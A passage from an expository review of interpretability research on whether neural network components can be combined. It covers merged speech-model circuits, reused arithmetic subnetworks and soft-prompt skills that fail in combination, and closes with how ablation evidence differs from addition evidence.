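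Two years later, *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) joined 39 circuits instead of two. It used HuBERT, a speech model, and recordings of 20 English speakers saying consonant-vowel syllables. Fifteen of the circuits each detected one vowel, and the other 24 each detected one consonant. Keeping every weight that belonged to either of two circuits worked badly for the vowels. Some circuits kept 2 to 3 per cent of the weights and others 15 to 20 per cent, so the denser circuit dominated. Even at equal density, a weight that helped one circuit could harm the other.

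Wei and colleagues solved the first problem by rescaling the circuits. For the second, they went through the network one matrix at a time and let circuits share a matrix only if each circuit's F1 score, which penalises both missed sounds and false alarms, stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. They merged circuits into pairs, pairs into fours and so on. If a later merge failed, they kept any sharing that had already worked.

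| System for identifying vowels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate circuits | 82.3% |
| Circuits merged one at a time | 77.9% |
| Circuits merged in pairs, then fours | 81.8% |
| Full HuBERT model | 86.4% |

Merging the circuits lowered the final system's accuracy on whole syllables by only 1.2 percentage points, from 66.0 per cent with circuits that shared nothing to 64.8 per cent. Wei and colleagues emphasise that none of the 39 circuits could identify a syllable alone. The new ability came from the surrounding procedure, in which another circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first and the system then puts the two detected sounds in that order. Merging did not produce this ability, because the system with separate circuits could identify syllables too.

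The small loss is also partly a result of the method, which rejects any merge that does too much harm. The amount of sharing it accepted is more informative. At least some circuits shared 99.5 per cent of the matrices, but all of them shared only 30.3 per cent, and the rest still need different versions for different sounds. These circuits are reusable in the sense that they can coexist with little loss, provided someone checks each merge.

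Small networks provide a better example of parts that use one another's results. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from binary numbers. They extracted the weights that mattered most for each calculation and used them as separate subnetworks. To compute a(a + b), they ran the addition subnetwork, rounded its output to zeros and ones, and fed the result and a into the multiplication subnetwork. They also calculated a² and ab separately and added them. Both methods worked without further training, and in networks trained with a strong enough penalty on large weights, they matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy on a(a + b).

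Rounding converts one subnetwork's output into the kind of input the next one was trained on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reuse depends on this compatibility. They also chose the calculations and how to combine them, whereas a researcher studying a language model would have to discover both.

### Skills that fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests what happens without such an interface. Its skills are soft prompts, blocks of 20 learned vectors placed in front of the input while the model's weights stay fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. The researchers trained each skill separately from the other new ones, then put two blocks in front of the same input.

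Nearly all the skills worked alone, but when the model had to use two together, average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent across seven pairings of model and task. When the model instead applied one skill, wrote down the answer and applied the other skill to it in a second run, accuracy was 88.2 to 100 per cent. The written answer plays the same role as the rounded output in the arithmetic network, although the second run also gives the model more computation.

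Some of the failures had nothing to do with the second skill. Leaving an empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its input disabled 63 of 66 trained skills. The researchers therefore retrained the skills with random material between each skill and its input, and compared each second skill with a random block of the same length and size. In two of the four models tested this way, the first skill still worked with the random block but failed with the real second skill in 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs, so the content of the second skill must matter in those cases. In the other two models, this pattern appeared in only 9 and 12 pairs, mostly because the random block often disabled the first skill.

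A replacement test on two models raised the most serious problem for reusable parts. The researchers trained skills next to fixed partners, and the pairs then worked 98.0 and 95.3 per cent of the time. They then replaced each partner with another block that had independently learned the same operation and was at least 90 per cent accurate alone. Accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent, which shows that parts that do the same job alone are not always interchangeable in combination.

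The researchers also looked inside the models for the cause. On the smaller models, transplanting internal states from a working run into a failing one raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 19, it worked better than transplanting a state from the wrong skill, so the improvement was not a general effect of intervening. But replacing the internal coordinates that appeared to carry a skill (the selected readouts) with their averages did not change the outcome in any of 32 cases.

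These results are compatible. A transplanted state may supply information that the failing run lacks, while the readouts may be redundant or may only reflect a skill that the model carries out elsewhere. *When Skills Fail to Compose* cautiously concludes that restoring a skill does not show why it failed.

The soft prompts' failure to work together shows that testing parts one at a time is not enough to predict whether they will combine. It doesn't show that a model's own circuits are equally incompatible, because soft prompts are added to a model rather than developed in its original training.

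### Matching the claim to the test

A result from removing part of a network supports a claim about deleting a behaviour, for the ablation and inputs that the researcher tested. It does not establish that strengthening the same part will produce the behaviour. For example, removing head L5H5 in GPT-2 small has a large effect, but adding it has almost none.

An addition result is evidence that adding something can induce a behaviour against a particular background. The transplants in *When Skills Fail to Compose* show that certain internal states can improve a failing combination. This doesn't establish that the combination failed because those states were missing, just as a patient's recovery after taking a drug doesn't establish that the illness came from a lack of it.

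Predicting how parts will work together requires testing them together, and the predictions extend only to combinations like those tested. For example, the skills that worked when tested with their training partners usually failed with replacement blocks that performed the same operations.
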